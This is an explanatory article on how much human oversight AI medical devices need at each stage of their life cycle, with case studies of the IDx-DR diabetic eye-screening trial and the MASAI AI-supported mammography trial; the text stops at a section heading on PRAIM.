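# How much human involvement AI medical devices need, from design to use

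## Who decides what in the life of an AI medical device

An AI medical device uses artificial intelligence, usually a model trained on patient data, for a medical purpose such as finding signs of cancer on a scan or working out a dose of insulin. The model may be built into hardware, such as a pump, or run as software on a hospital server or a phone. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,500 such devices by April 2026. Radiology accounts for 76% of the authorisations, and 68% date from 2022 or later.

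The most visible human decision about an AI medical device is whether a doctor acts on its output. Long before that, people decide what the device is for, whose data it will learn from and how many errors are acceptable. Once it is in use, someone has to notice when it stops working well. The amount of human involvement a device needs can therefore differ at each stage of its life.

### What makes software a medical device

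Whether software is a medical device depends on its purpose, not its technology. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, explain that regulators in both the United States and the European Union go by the intended use, meaning the maker's statement of what the device is for, on which patients and by whom it will be used. Regulators judge this from the labelling, the maker's claims and what the software does. A disclaimer, such as OpenAI's statement to users that ChatGPT is not a medical device, would not exempt a product from regulation if its vendor promoted it for diagnosis.

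Software typically counts as a medical device if it produces or ranks diagnoses or treatments for a particular patient, but not if it organises or summarises information for a person who can verify it independently. A program that helps one hospital shift hand over to the next is also not a device. A clinician's ability to check the output therefore helps determine whether a regulator examines the software at all, which gives makers some reason to present their products as easy to check.

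The manufacturer writes the intended use, builds and tests the device, and is legally responsible for it. The regulator judges whether the evidence supports that intended use and which later changes need a new review. Hospitals install the device and train their staff. Clinicians advise and label data during development, and later use the device and accept or override its outputs. Patients supply the data and live with the results, and they are also the users of devices made for the home. Many recent products also involve a supplier, another company whose general-purpose model the manufacturer has built on.

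### Eight steps and the decisions in them

National regulators write common technical documents through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). Its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, 7 April 2026) divides the life of a device into eight steps. The FDA and the British regulator chair the working group that wrote the draft, and IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled* page lists GE Healthcare, Siemens Healthineers, Philips and Medtronic among the companies with members in the group.

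N93 is still a draft. IMDRF (2026) took comments on it from 11 April to 11 July and undertook to consider them before finalising the text. In early September, IMDRF's list of technical documents did not include a final N93, and its newest entry was a paper of 6 August on change plans. Even a final version would not be binding by itself. N93 states that it is neither regulation nor guidance, and IMDRF (2025) leaves implementation of its documents to each national authority, which may need a year or more.

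In *planning and design*, the maker first decides whether the product needs AI at all, a step that is easy to skip. The group notes that for some medical uses the risks of AI may exceed the benefits, and it asks makers to consider a rules-based program instead. The maker also writes the intended use, sets provisional standards for acceptable performance and picks a kind of model, preferably a simple one where users must understand the reasons for an output. In its final principles of good machine learning practice, IMDRF (2025) calls for expertise from several disciplines to inform the intended use. If the maker doesn't involve clinicians until testing, they will have had no say in the intended use, which shapes the later decisions.

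*Data collection and management* depends mainly on the reference standard, the answer that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Someone must choose its source, such as one radiologist, a panel of radiologists or a biopsy. Before collecting any data, the maker also decides which patients to include. It also checks whether the people, scanners and sites in the data resemble those of the intended use. Even work that looks clerical requires judgement. Hospital records, for instance, partly reflect what patients could afford or preferred, so a model trained on them may learn patterns that do not hold in another health system.

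In *model building and tuning*, engineers choose the type of model, the measure to optimise and the features, or input variables. Clinical knowledge informs the choice of features. In the group's example of a device that predicts preterm birth, sensible features include earlier preterm births, the mother's age and body mass index, and certain infections. Where nobody can give a biological reason for a feature, the group accepts that wider testing on varied data may make up for the missing explanation.

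*Verification and validation* follow. In verification the maker checks that the device meets its written requirements. In validation the maker shows that the finished device does what its intended use says. (Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for adjusting a model during training, a usage that IMDRF discourages for medical devices.) Two figures recur in these tests. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the device flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the device clears:

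sensitivity = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

specificity = true negatives / (true negatives + false positives)

Suppose that a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It flags 90 of the sick and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy people, so half of its 180 alarms are false. If only 20 of the 1,000 are sick, the same device flags 18 of them along with 98 healthy people, and about 84% of the alarms are false. The job of the staff who follow up the alarms therefore depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people screened.

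Most such models produce a score, and the maker picks the threshold above which the device raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more disease but produces more false alarms. Calculation alone cannot determine the threshold, because the maker must weigh the harm of a missed case against the burden of a needless follow-up. The maker can also limit how much of this judgment is left to the user. In the group's example of a thermometer, the same underlying model can report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "fever", or only a positive or negative result.

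After a device is tested, a person has to decide whether its results are good enough. The group lists three considerations for this decision, which are how serious the condition is, whether an earlier screening or a later confirmation would catch mistakes, and whether an intervention can start from the output without further clinical oversight. For devices that advise a clinician, the group wants makers to consider studies of the clinician and the device working together, because the two can perform poorly as a team even when the model is good.

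During *deployment*, the hospital's staff join the maker in connecting the device to local systems, training the users and deciding whether to begin with a few sites. They may also customise the device, which means choosing among settings the maker has already validated, or localise it, which means retraining the model on the site's own data. Retraining can change the device's behaviour, so the regulator is involved again, in some countries by approving a change plan in advance.

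The law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring a device after release, but the hospital holds much of the data. IMDRF's working group acknowledges this mismatch and asks manufacturers to consider how to share the duties and tell users about them. In *operations and monitoring*, software does most of the routine work by logging outputs and sending alerts, while people set the alert limits and respond. They look mainly for drift, a change in a model's performance caused by changes in patients, equipment, practice or an underlying model. *Real-world performance evaluation* is the slower study of how well the device works in care. If clinicians keep overriding a device whose logs look normal, for example, the group suggests that the manufacturer investigate, perhaps by interviewing them. The manufacturer may then retrain the model or rewrite only the labelling.

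The last step is withdrawal, or *sunsetting*. Somebody decides when support ends, how much notice the sites get, and how long to keep the data in case of a later inquiry.

### What the draft asks of human oversight

IMDRF's working group calls human oversight essential throughout a device's life cycle, not only when a doctor approves its outputs. During design, the group says, people who know the users' needs should help ensure that users can interpret an output, override or reverse it, and interrupt the automation. Clinicians can help choose features, label data, judge whether a model makes clinical sense and spot bias. After release, people should watch for falling performance, unexpected failures and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence.

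The group covers all this in less than a page. It names no minimum number of expert labellers, no share of outputs that a clinician should review and no type of device that must have a clinician's approval. For complicated workflows it recommends trial periods with "sufficient human oversight" but does not say what would suffice. Some vagueness is reasonable in a document meant for everything from a thermometer to an insulin pump, but it leaves makers without a way to tell how much oversight is enough.

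The draft also lists over-reliance, verification fatigue, alert overload and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of human–AI interaction. The group warns that such problems may develop over time and go unnoticed in testing and early use. If so, a maker cannot rely on testing before release to show that a clinician's check will keep working.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on AI use phrases about a loop to describe the human role while a system is running. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, and a person watches and can intervene or review afterwards. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes in the individual case. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) adds a human in command, who decides when and how to use a system.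 Its example is a regulator that sets rules for AI in healthcare.

Researchers use "in the loop" to mean different things. Kowald and colleagues count people as in the loop if they *can* intervene in a decision. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, describe human participation as necessary for a human-in-the-loop system to function, and they note that the field lacks standard terms. The difference matters in a clinic, where a physician who could have rejected a recommendation but never opened it was in the loop by the first definition but not the second.

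The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes that US physicians use for billing, classifies software by its role in interpreting medical data. Assistive software detects something of clinical interest, for example by marking a spot on an image, without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures, for example by calculating the volume of a heart chamber. In both classes, a physician interprets the result and reports on it. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion with no physician involved at that moment. The AMA subdivides this class by what happens next. Some products only offer options, which a physician must put into effect. Others start a course of action and give the physician an opportunity to override it. With the most autonomous products, the physician must take the initiative to contest what the software has started.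 The AMA therefore calls some products autonomous even though they leave treatment entirely to a doctor. In a narrower sense, a device is autonomous only if its output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case.

All of these terms describe use and give little information about development. LumineticsCore, formerly IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, analyses photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a primary-care clinic a result without a clinician reading the image. Developing it still took a great deal of human work. The designers built the software to detect the kinds of lesion that eye specialists look for. Trained graders at a reading centre supplied the reference standard in the trial that supported its authorisation.

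The reverse is also possible. Suppose a program drafts treatment recommendations from patients' records for a cardiologist to sign. Its maker licenses a language model from another company, writes a page of instructions and labels no data. A human is in the loop in the strictest sense, because no recommendation takes effect until the cardiologist approves it. Yet no cardiologist chose the training data or defined a correct answer. The supplier's staff surely put a lot of work into the model, but they built it for general use, and the maker can inspect little of it. The cardiologist's review of each draft has to make up for cardiologists' absence from the model's development and the maker's limited ability to inspect it.

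Who does the approving also matters. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback On Regulatory Approach For Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. The agency raises a similar question about generalists who use software to do a specialist's work.

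### Conventional and generative models

The eye-screening software uses conventional models, and the imagined drafting program uses a generative one. Armoundas and Singh describe the difference. A conventional model learns to map inputs to targets by estimating p(y | x), the probability of the label y given the input x, and training penalises it for giving the correct label a low probability. Its possible outputs are fixed from the start, for example "disease" and "no disease". A generative model learns the distribution of the data and draws new examples from it. A language model does this one fragment of a word at a time. It estimates the probability of each possible next fragment, given the text so far, and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

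This variation is separate from changes to the model itself. A locked model does not change after release unless its maker issues an update, and a locked conventional model ordinarily gives the same output for the same image. A language model with frozen parameters can still give different answers to the same input. Often the device maker does not control when the language model changes, because it is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that a supplier updates on its own schedule. Other parts of the device can change too. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA points to the prompts (the instructions that steer the model), the way the device retrieves documents, its guardrails and its user interface.

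For a conventional model, labelling often takes up most of the clinicians' time. Specialists grade thousands of images, and the grades are used to train and test the model. A maker who builds on a foundation model may need no labels for training but still needs correct answers for testing, so clinicians spend less time labelling and more time writing test questions and judging replies. IMDRF's working group also tells makers to check the supplier's credibility and the model's origin, update history and length of support. It warns that general-purpose models have typically not been trained on data that represent the patients in question. Makers can narrow that gap by training the model further on more suitable data (fine-tuning), which brings back some of the labelling.

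Testing changes more with generative models, because a person with clinical knowledge usually has to read the output. A computer can compare each output of a conventional model with the reference standard and calculate sensitivity and specificity. Free text has no single correct answer to compare against. Two differently worded recommendations may both be right, and a fluent one may rest on an invented finding. Testers also can't try every input when users may type anything. *FDA In Flux* (Mintz, 2026) reports that the FDA is therefore considering tests that resemble the way clinicians qualify, with more scrutiny for devices that act more independently or could do more harm through an error. Makers can also use shadow deployment, running the model on live cases while hiding its outputs from those who give care. This works for both kinds of model, but someone has to read the hidden text if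 the model is generative.

Armoundas and Singh seem to go too far in claiming that nobody can assess a foundation model's error rate, because its training data are unknown. A maker can measure errors on new cases with known answers, whatever data the model was trained on. But the maker cannot rule out that a published test case was in the training data, and a good score on such a case may show only memory. Clinicians therefore have to keep supplying new cases, a recurring task that is mostly unnecessary for a conventional device with its own separate test set.

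After release, a locked conventional model drifts because the world around it changes, and staff can often see this in simple counts, such as a rising share of positive results. With a generative device, staff must also distinguish real decline from ordinary variation between answers, and IMDRF's working group suggests that makers develop measures for this. It also suggests keeping logs of prompts and answers, with privacy safeguards, to detect uses the maker never intended. Armoundas and Singh call such a change in use "human drift". They think evaluating a generative device requires a human expert in the loop, and recommend regular internal reviews of its outputs and local boards to rule on errors.

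Nobody can read every answer a widely used product gives. According to Mintz, the FDA is weighing whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, including repeated benchmark tests and clinicians' review of a sample of outputs. Some of the expert work that a conventional device needs only once, before release, would then continue for as long as an AI device is in use.

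## Diabetic eye screening with no clinician reading the image

The eye-screening software IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, needs eye specialists mostly before release. The FDA (2018) permitted its sale on 11 April 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to blood vessels in the retina, at the back of the eye. Treatment works best early, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to the disease each year and that fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule. Most of these patients visit a primary-care clinic, but the doctors there may not feel able to judge a retina. IDx, which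 made the software, wanted the clinic's existing staff to do the screening during an ordinary visit.

### One disease, one camera, two results

The FDA authorised the software only to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. Clinics may use it with only one model of camera. ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018) quotes the two possible results from the FDA's announcement. Patients with more than mild retinopathy are told to see an eye-care professional, and the rest are told to return for screening in 12 months.

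Each limit removes a judgement someone would otherwise have to make. The software is not for people with known retinopathy, so it does not have to assess whether a treatment is working. It works with only one camera, so the maker could test it on the kind of picture it would receive in use. It gives only two results, and a nurse can act on either without knowing anything about retinas.

The developers also limited the software to looking for signs by which eye doctors have long recognised the disease, including microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), haemorrhages and fatty deposits. They trained a separate detector for each kind of lesion, using more than a million image patches in all, and another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into one result. Abràmoff and colleagues prefer this design to a single network that is trained on whole photographs and finds its own features. The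 signs are the same in every ethnic group, which should reduce the risk of racial bias, and several overlapping detectors should cope better with small disturbances in an image. These are sensible reasons to expect the software to work well, but only a trial could show that it did.

In the trial, staff who had never photographed an eye learned to do it in four hours. They took two pictures of each eye, and a separate algorithm checked within seconds whether the quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with eyedrops and tried up to three more times.

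Some patients still had no result after that. Under the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, clinics should retest these patients immediately or refer them to an eye-care provider, because they may have sight-threatening disease or a cataract. This rule does a lot to make the software's autonomy acceptable, because the software can pass the hardest cases to a person instead of guessing.

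A narrow scope also means the software can miss signs of other diseases that a specialist might notice in the same photographs. In the trial, the reading centre noted an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 patients, and the software flagged only five of them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the 819 patients they analysed might have had glaucoma and received no referral. The FDA therefore requires a warning that the software does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease. Clinic staff also have to make sure the device is used within its limits, because it receives only photographs and no information about existing diagnoses.

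### The pivotal trial

A trial led by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff enrolled 900 adults at ten US primary-care sites from January to July 2017. IDx, the company he founded, paid for it. Several arrangements limited the company's influence. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to the software and the results until it ended. A separate research company monitored the sites, and the FDA commented on the design in advance.

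After a staff member had run the device, a professional photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes with another camera and made an optical coherence tomography scan, which measures the thickness of the retina. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the device's result. The reference standard therefore came from experts who had better pictures than the device did. In an earlier laboratory study, where experts graded the same photographs that the software analysed, a nearly identical version had a sensitivity of 97%. As Abràmoff and colleagues expected, sensitivity was lower in the clinic.

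| Measure | Value the test had to rule out | Preset target | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

Sensitivity and specificity both beat their targets, but the formal test only had to show that sensitivity was above 75%. The lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is below the 85% target, so the true figure could be somewhat under it. The specificity is corrected for a change partway through the trial, when the team began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases. Without the correction, it was 89.5%.

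The device gave a result for 819 (96.1%) of the 852 patients whom the reading centre could grade. Ten of the other 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If a clinic refers everyone without a result, as the FDA's rule allows, these ten also reach an eye doctor. Counting all 33 as referrals gives a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 86%, which arguably describe the whole procedure more fairly.

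Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race or ethnicity on accuracy, but the analysis included only 12 Asian patients, so they could hardly have detected an effect in that group. Black participants made up 28% of the patients in the analysis but 47% of the 73 who had to be left out. The paper reports no significant difference by race between the included and excluded patients, yet a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The software may not be the cause of the gap, since 40 of the 73 lacked a grade from the reading centre.

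Doctors also miss cases when they examine patients' eyes. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged against the same kind of reference standard. Many patients never attend an examination, and for them the alternative to the device was no screening.

### What a missed case costs

How far a patient can trust a result depends on the predictive values, which are the share of positive results that are correct and the share of negative results that are correct. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 10% have more than mild retinopathy, and the device performs as it did in the trial:

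- Of the 100 patients with the disease, it flags 87 and misses 13.
- Of the 900 without it, it clears 816 and wrongly flags 84.

positive predictive value = 87 / (87 + 84) ≈ 51%

negative predictive value = 816 / (816 + 13) ≈ 98%

When 10% of the patients screened have the disease, about half of the referrals are unnecessary. In the trial, where roughly 24% of patients had it, the positive predictive value was 73% and the negative predictive value was 96%. At 10%, the negative predictive value is 98%, which is less impressive than it sounds because 90% of these patients don't have the disease. A negative result lowers a patient's chance of having it from 10% to about 1.6%.

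The FDA judged that a false alarm does little harm because it leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway, and an eye doctor confirms the disease before anyone treats it. A missed case can delay treatment and lead to some loss of sight. The agency accepted this risk because retinopathy progresses slowly, which gives later screenings more chances to find it, and because all patients should still see an eye-care professional as usual.

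The second reason is weak because the device is largely for people who do not go to an eye doctor. The first is stronger, but if the software misses a case, it will probably miss it again at a repeat screening unless the disease has progressed. In a separate test, IDx screened 24 people ten times each, with different operators and cameras. The result was the same every time for 23 of them and differed once for the other.

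Most missed patients would therefore presumably be protected by a positive result later, when the disease was worse and they had more lesions. In the trial, the device flagged every patient at or above level 43 on the standard severity scale, on which more-than-mild disease starts at level 35. Macular oedema, or swelling at the centre of the retina, is more worrying because it can occur at any stage of retinopathy. The device missed three of the 19 patients whose scans showed it.

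Missed cases are also hard to notice once the device is in use. An eye clinic examines the patients the device refers, so it soon finds the false alarms. Nobody routinely examines patients with a negative result, and the FDA's special requirements for this type of device do not include having a specialist re-read a sample of their photographs. A clinic may learn of a missed case only when the patient's sight gets worse.

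### Who is liable for an error

IDx now trades as Digital Diagnostics, and its brochure states that the company "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". The main argument for making the company liable is that it controls almost everything that determines whether the device reads a photograph correctly. At the design stage, it chose the disease and lesions to detect, the threshold for a positive result and the images used to train the detectors. In the trial, a reading centre supplied the correct answers, and the FDA judged whether the results were good enough.

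Once the device is in use, the clinic's staff choose which patients to screen and take the photographs, and a physician passes on the referral. The company decides when to update the software, but under an agreed protocol it must apply to the FDA again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The physician doesn't read the photographs and usually can't check the result, which is why the clinic bought the device.

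Liability can also affect how companies and physicians behave. A company that pays for missed cases has a financial reason to look for them, which matters when nobody else is likely to. Physicians held liable for readings they could not check might refuse to use the device or send every photograph to a specialist, which would defeat its purpose. Responsibility for the reading is easier to assign with assistive software, because a physician still interprets the image.

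One reply is that a company's promise is weaker than a legal rule. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes the manufacturer's liability as contractual and the arrangement as innovative but exceptional. A contract binds the company to the clinic, not directly to the patient, and the company could offer different terms to its next customer. The company's ability to keep its promise also depends on its insurance and finances.

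Another reply is that many failures have nothing to do with the algorithm. Staff may screen someone who already has retinopathy, or no one might arrange the appointment after a positive result. According to the FDA's summary, physicians are still responsible for reviewing the results and advising patients on referral.

The hardest problem is defining an error. The device misses about 13 of every 100 cases when it works as the FDA expected. If the company compensates every patient the device misses, it is insuring patients against the known limits of its product. If it pays only when the device performs worse than in the trial, most missed patients get nothing, and a single missed case cannot show whether performance has fallen. A company that pays for missed cases but not for false alarms also has a reason to lower the threshold, which would send more healthy people to eye clinics. The argument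 from control is convincing for a misread photograph, but it does not settle what the company owes for expected misses.

### Competitors, payment and uptake

Later devices had an easier route to market because the FDA could compare them with one it had already authorised. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists three competitors, EyeArt (cleared by the FDA in August 2020), AEYE-DS (November 2022) and iPredict-DR (2 July 2026). The FDA also cleared new versions of IDx-DR, the original device, in 2021 and 2022.

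American clinics have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review, cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had AI screening between 2019 and 2023. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, but that number does not show how many patients each clinic screens.

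### Unreadable photographs and disputed grades

Outside the trial, the device has often failed to give a result. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025), IDx-DR could analyse the photographs of only 1,145 (66.7%) of the 1,716 patients whom doctors examined. In *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024), the software rejected the photographs of 209 of 1,350 patients, but two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of its negative results.

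Eyedrops may explain much of the gap. In the trial, 23.6% of the patients with a result got one only after staff had widened their pupils with drops. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists one American clinic study in which staff used IDx-DR without drops and 35% of the images were unreadable. Drops take staff time and can add half an hour to a visit, and a busy clinic may not have that time.

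Eye clinics receive more referrals when more patients have no result. If 1,000 patients are screened at 10% prevalence and everyone without a result is referred, the trial's share of unreadable photographs leads to about 200 referrals. If a third of patients have no result, there are about 450 referrals, and the device saves far less specialist work.

Better cameras may solve part of the problem. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes an Israeli clinic where one operator with an hour's training, using no dilating drops, got results for 245 of 256 patients. The source is a company press release, and a single operator at one clinic may not be typical.

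Accuracy also depends on the reference standard. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (2024), IDx-DR found 141 of 142 patients with disease that needed a referral, but it flagged 332 people in all, for a specificity of about 69%. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity in the same patients was 91% under one grading standard and 68% under another, because the experts' definition of the disease differed.

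### Whether patients reach an eye doctor

Screening prevents blindness only if patients with a positive result then see an eye doctor. Leigh and colleagues pooled six studies of AI-assisted screening and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend follow-up as under the usual arrangements (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). They rate the certainty of the evidence as low, because results varied widely and studies with less favourable results may have gone unpublished. Some clinics also phoned patients or sent reminders, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the AI.

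The largest difference came from ACCESS, a randomised trial of IDx-DR at an American diabetes centre for young people, who are outside the device's authorised age range. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) reports that all the patients in the AI group completed an eye examination, because the device provided it during the visit, compared with 22% of those whom staff referred in the usual way. Of the 25 patients with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye-care provider, compared with the same 22% of the control group. This second comparison is uneven because the AI figure covers only patients who had just received an abnormal result, while the control figure covers all 83 young people with a routine referral.

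A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of faster results. All 275 patients had a positive result from the software, but half learned of it at once and the others waited three to five days for a human grader's result. Attendance at follow-up was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second. Immediate results seem to increase attendance, though a human reader on site could presumably provide them too.

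In a larger trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania, 35.9% of patients who needed a referral after AI-supported screening saw a specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% after standard screening, according to LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026). Almost two-thirds of those referred after AI-supported screening did not see a specialist in that time, so people are still needed to help patients get to their appointments, whether a clinician or AI reads the image.

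### Screening where human graders already work

England already has a national screening programme with trained graders, so AI there would replace a human reader rather than make up for the lack of one. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and Owen (2025) tested eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from the programme in north-east London. AOP's *UK researchers test performance of AI algorithms* (2025) reports that the systems were highly sensitive to medium- and high-risk disease and performed similarly across population groups. The researchers invited 25 companies whose systems carried the CE mark required for sale in Europe. Seventeen did not take part, so the study does not show how well their products work.

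## Breast screening that replaces one of two human readers

In European breast screening, two radiologists usually read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) independently, whereas an American primary-care clinic that screens eyes has nobody to read the images. The radiologists can refer a difficult or disputed case to a consensus meeting. The programme then either recalls the woman for further tests or invites her back at the next round, typically about two years later. In the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis*, an expert panel suggests double reading over single reading.

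Double reading takes a lot of specialists' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes radiologists in understaffed programmes who read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal. Even two readers miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites data from the German programme for 2011 to 2016, when screening detected only about 70% of cancers. AI could reduce the number of readings, catch cancers that readers overlook, or do both.

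### How MASAI shared out the readings

The best evidence comes from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial in south-west Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening at four sites, and 172 declined to take part (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). A computer randomly assigned the others to standard double reading or to reading with AI.

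In the AI group, the program Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on images that scored 8 or more. It failed to produce a score for 342 women, and two radiologists read their images as usual.

The maker had calibrated the scores so that about a tenth of examinations would fall into each of the ten groups. If 90% of women get one reading and 10% get two, the average is

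0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman

which is 45% fewer than the two readings of the standard system. In the trial only 7.2% of examinations scored 10. Radiologists made 1.15 readings per woman in the AI group and 2.07 in the other, a reduction of 44.2%. Both averages are slightly higher than the reading rules alone would give, apparently because the totals also count two readings for each consensus meeting.

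The radiologists could see the score before they looked at the images, but they were instructed to turn on the marks only after reading the case themselves. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence the radiologists, although the same kind of influence produces automation bias elsewhere. Expecting few cancers among low-scoring images should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms, and expecting more among high-scoring images should help them miss fewer cancers.

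### More cancers and few extra recalls

The trial's main results appeared in two papers. Hernström and colleagues reported on detection and workload. In January 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

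| Measure | Reading with AI | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99–1.17) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91–1.11) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% | 1.19 (1.04–1.37) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |

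Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the group screened without AI, and had only seven more false positives. The radiologists' judgment did much to keep false positives low. The software placed 655 examinations in its highest risk group, and the instructions told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9% of them. Recalling the whole group would have brought back about 400 more women for tests.

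The trial compared two whole procedures, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the radiologists' greater care with high-risk images. The radiologists also knew which images had AI support. The Swedish programme recalls few women by international standards. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The same procedure might work less well with less experienced readers.

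### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

A higher detection rate can be good or bad because it includes both harmful and harmless cancers. Some of the extra cancers would have killed the woman if nobody had found them early. Others would never have harmed her, and finding them leads to needless surgery or radiotherapy, a problem called overdiagnosis.

The rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, gives a better idea of whether screening finds dangerous cancers. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening and have a higher mortality. Some grow quickly after the last mammogram, and others were already visible on it but were missed. If AI catches dangerous cancers that radiologists would have missed, fewer should appear between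 rounds. The MASAI trial did not measure deaths, but Kristina Lång, who led it, told Live Science, in *'A second set of eyes'*, that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality".

The researchers had decided in advance that reading with AI would pass if its interval cancer rate was no more than 20% higher than that of double reading. It passed narrowly, with a confidence interval running from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) described the result as a 12% reduction. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with double reading, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The data support the claim that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most women, but not yet the claim that AI prevents interval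 cancers.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Interval cancers count here as the ones that screening missed:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) ≈ 73.8%

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding an overdiagnosed cancer raises sensitivity as much as finding a dangerous one. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only about 11 fewer found afterwards, which leaves about 65 extra diagnoses. The groups were randomized, so they should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the extra diagnoses may be due to chance, some are probably cancers that the next screening round would have found anyway, and some may be overdiagnosis. The next round could help separate these explanations, because if AI led to earlier detection, that round should find fewer cancers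 in the AI group.

The types of cancer found give mixed evidence on overdiagnosis. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began, and some such cancers never do. Hernström and colleagues stress that none of the extra ductal cancers in situ were of the lowest grade. But radiologists with AI found 100 invasive cancers of the lowest grade, which usually grow slowly, compared with 67 in the other group. They also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the small size of most of the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. It is probably right about some of them, but overdiagnosed cancers would be expected to be small too.

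### PRAIM, where radiologists chose whether to use AI

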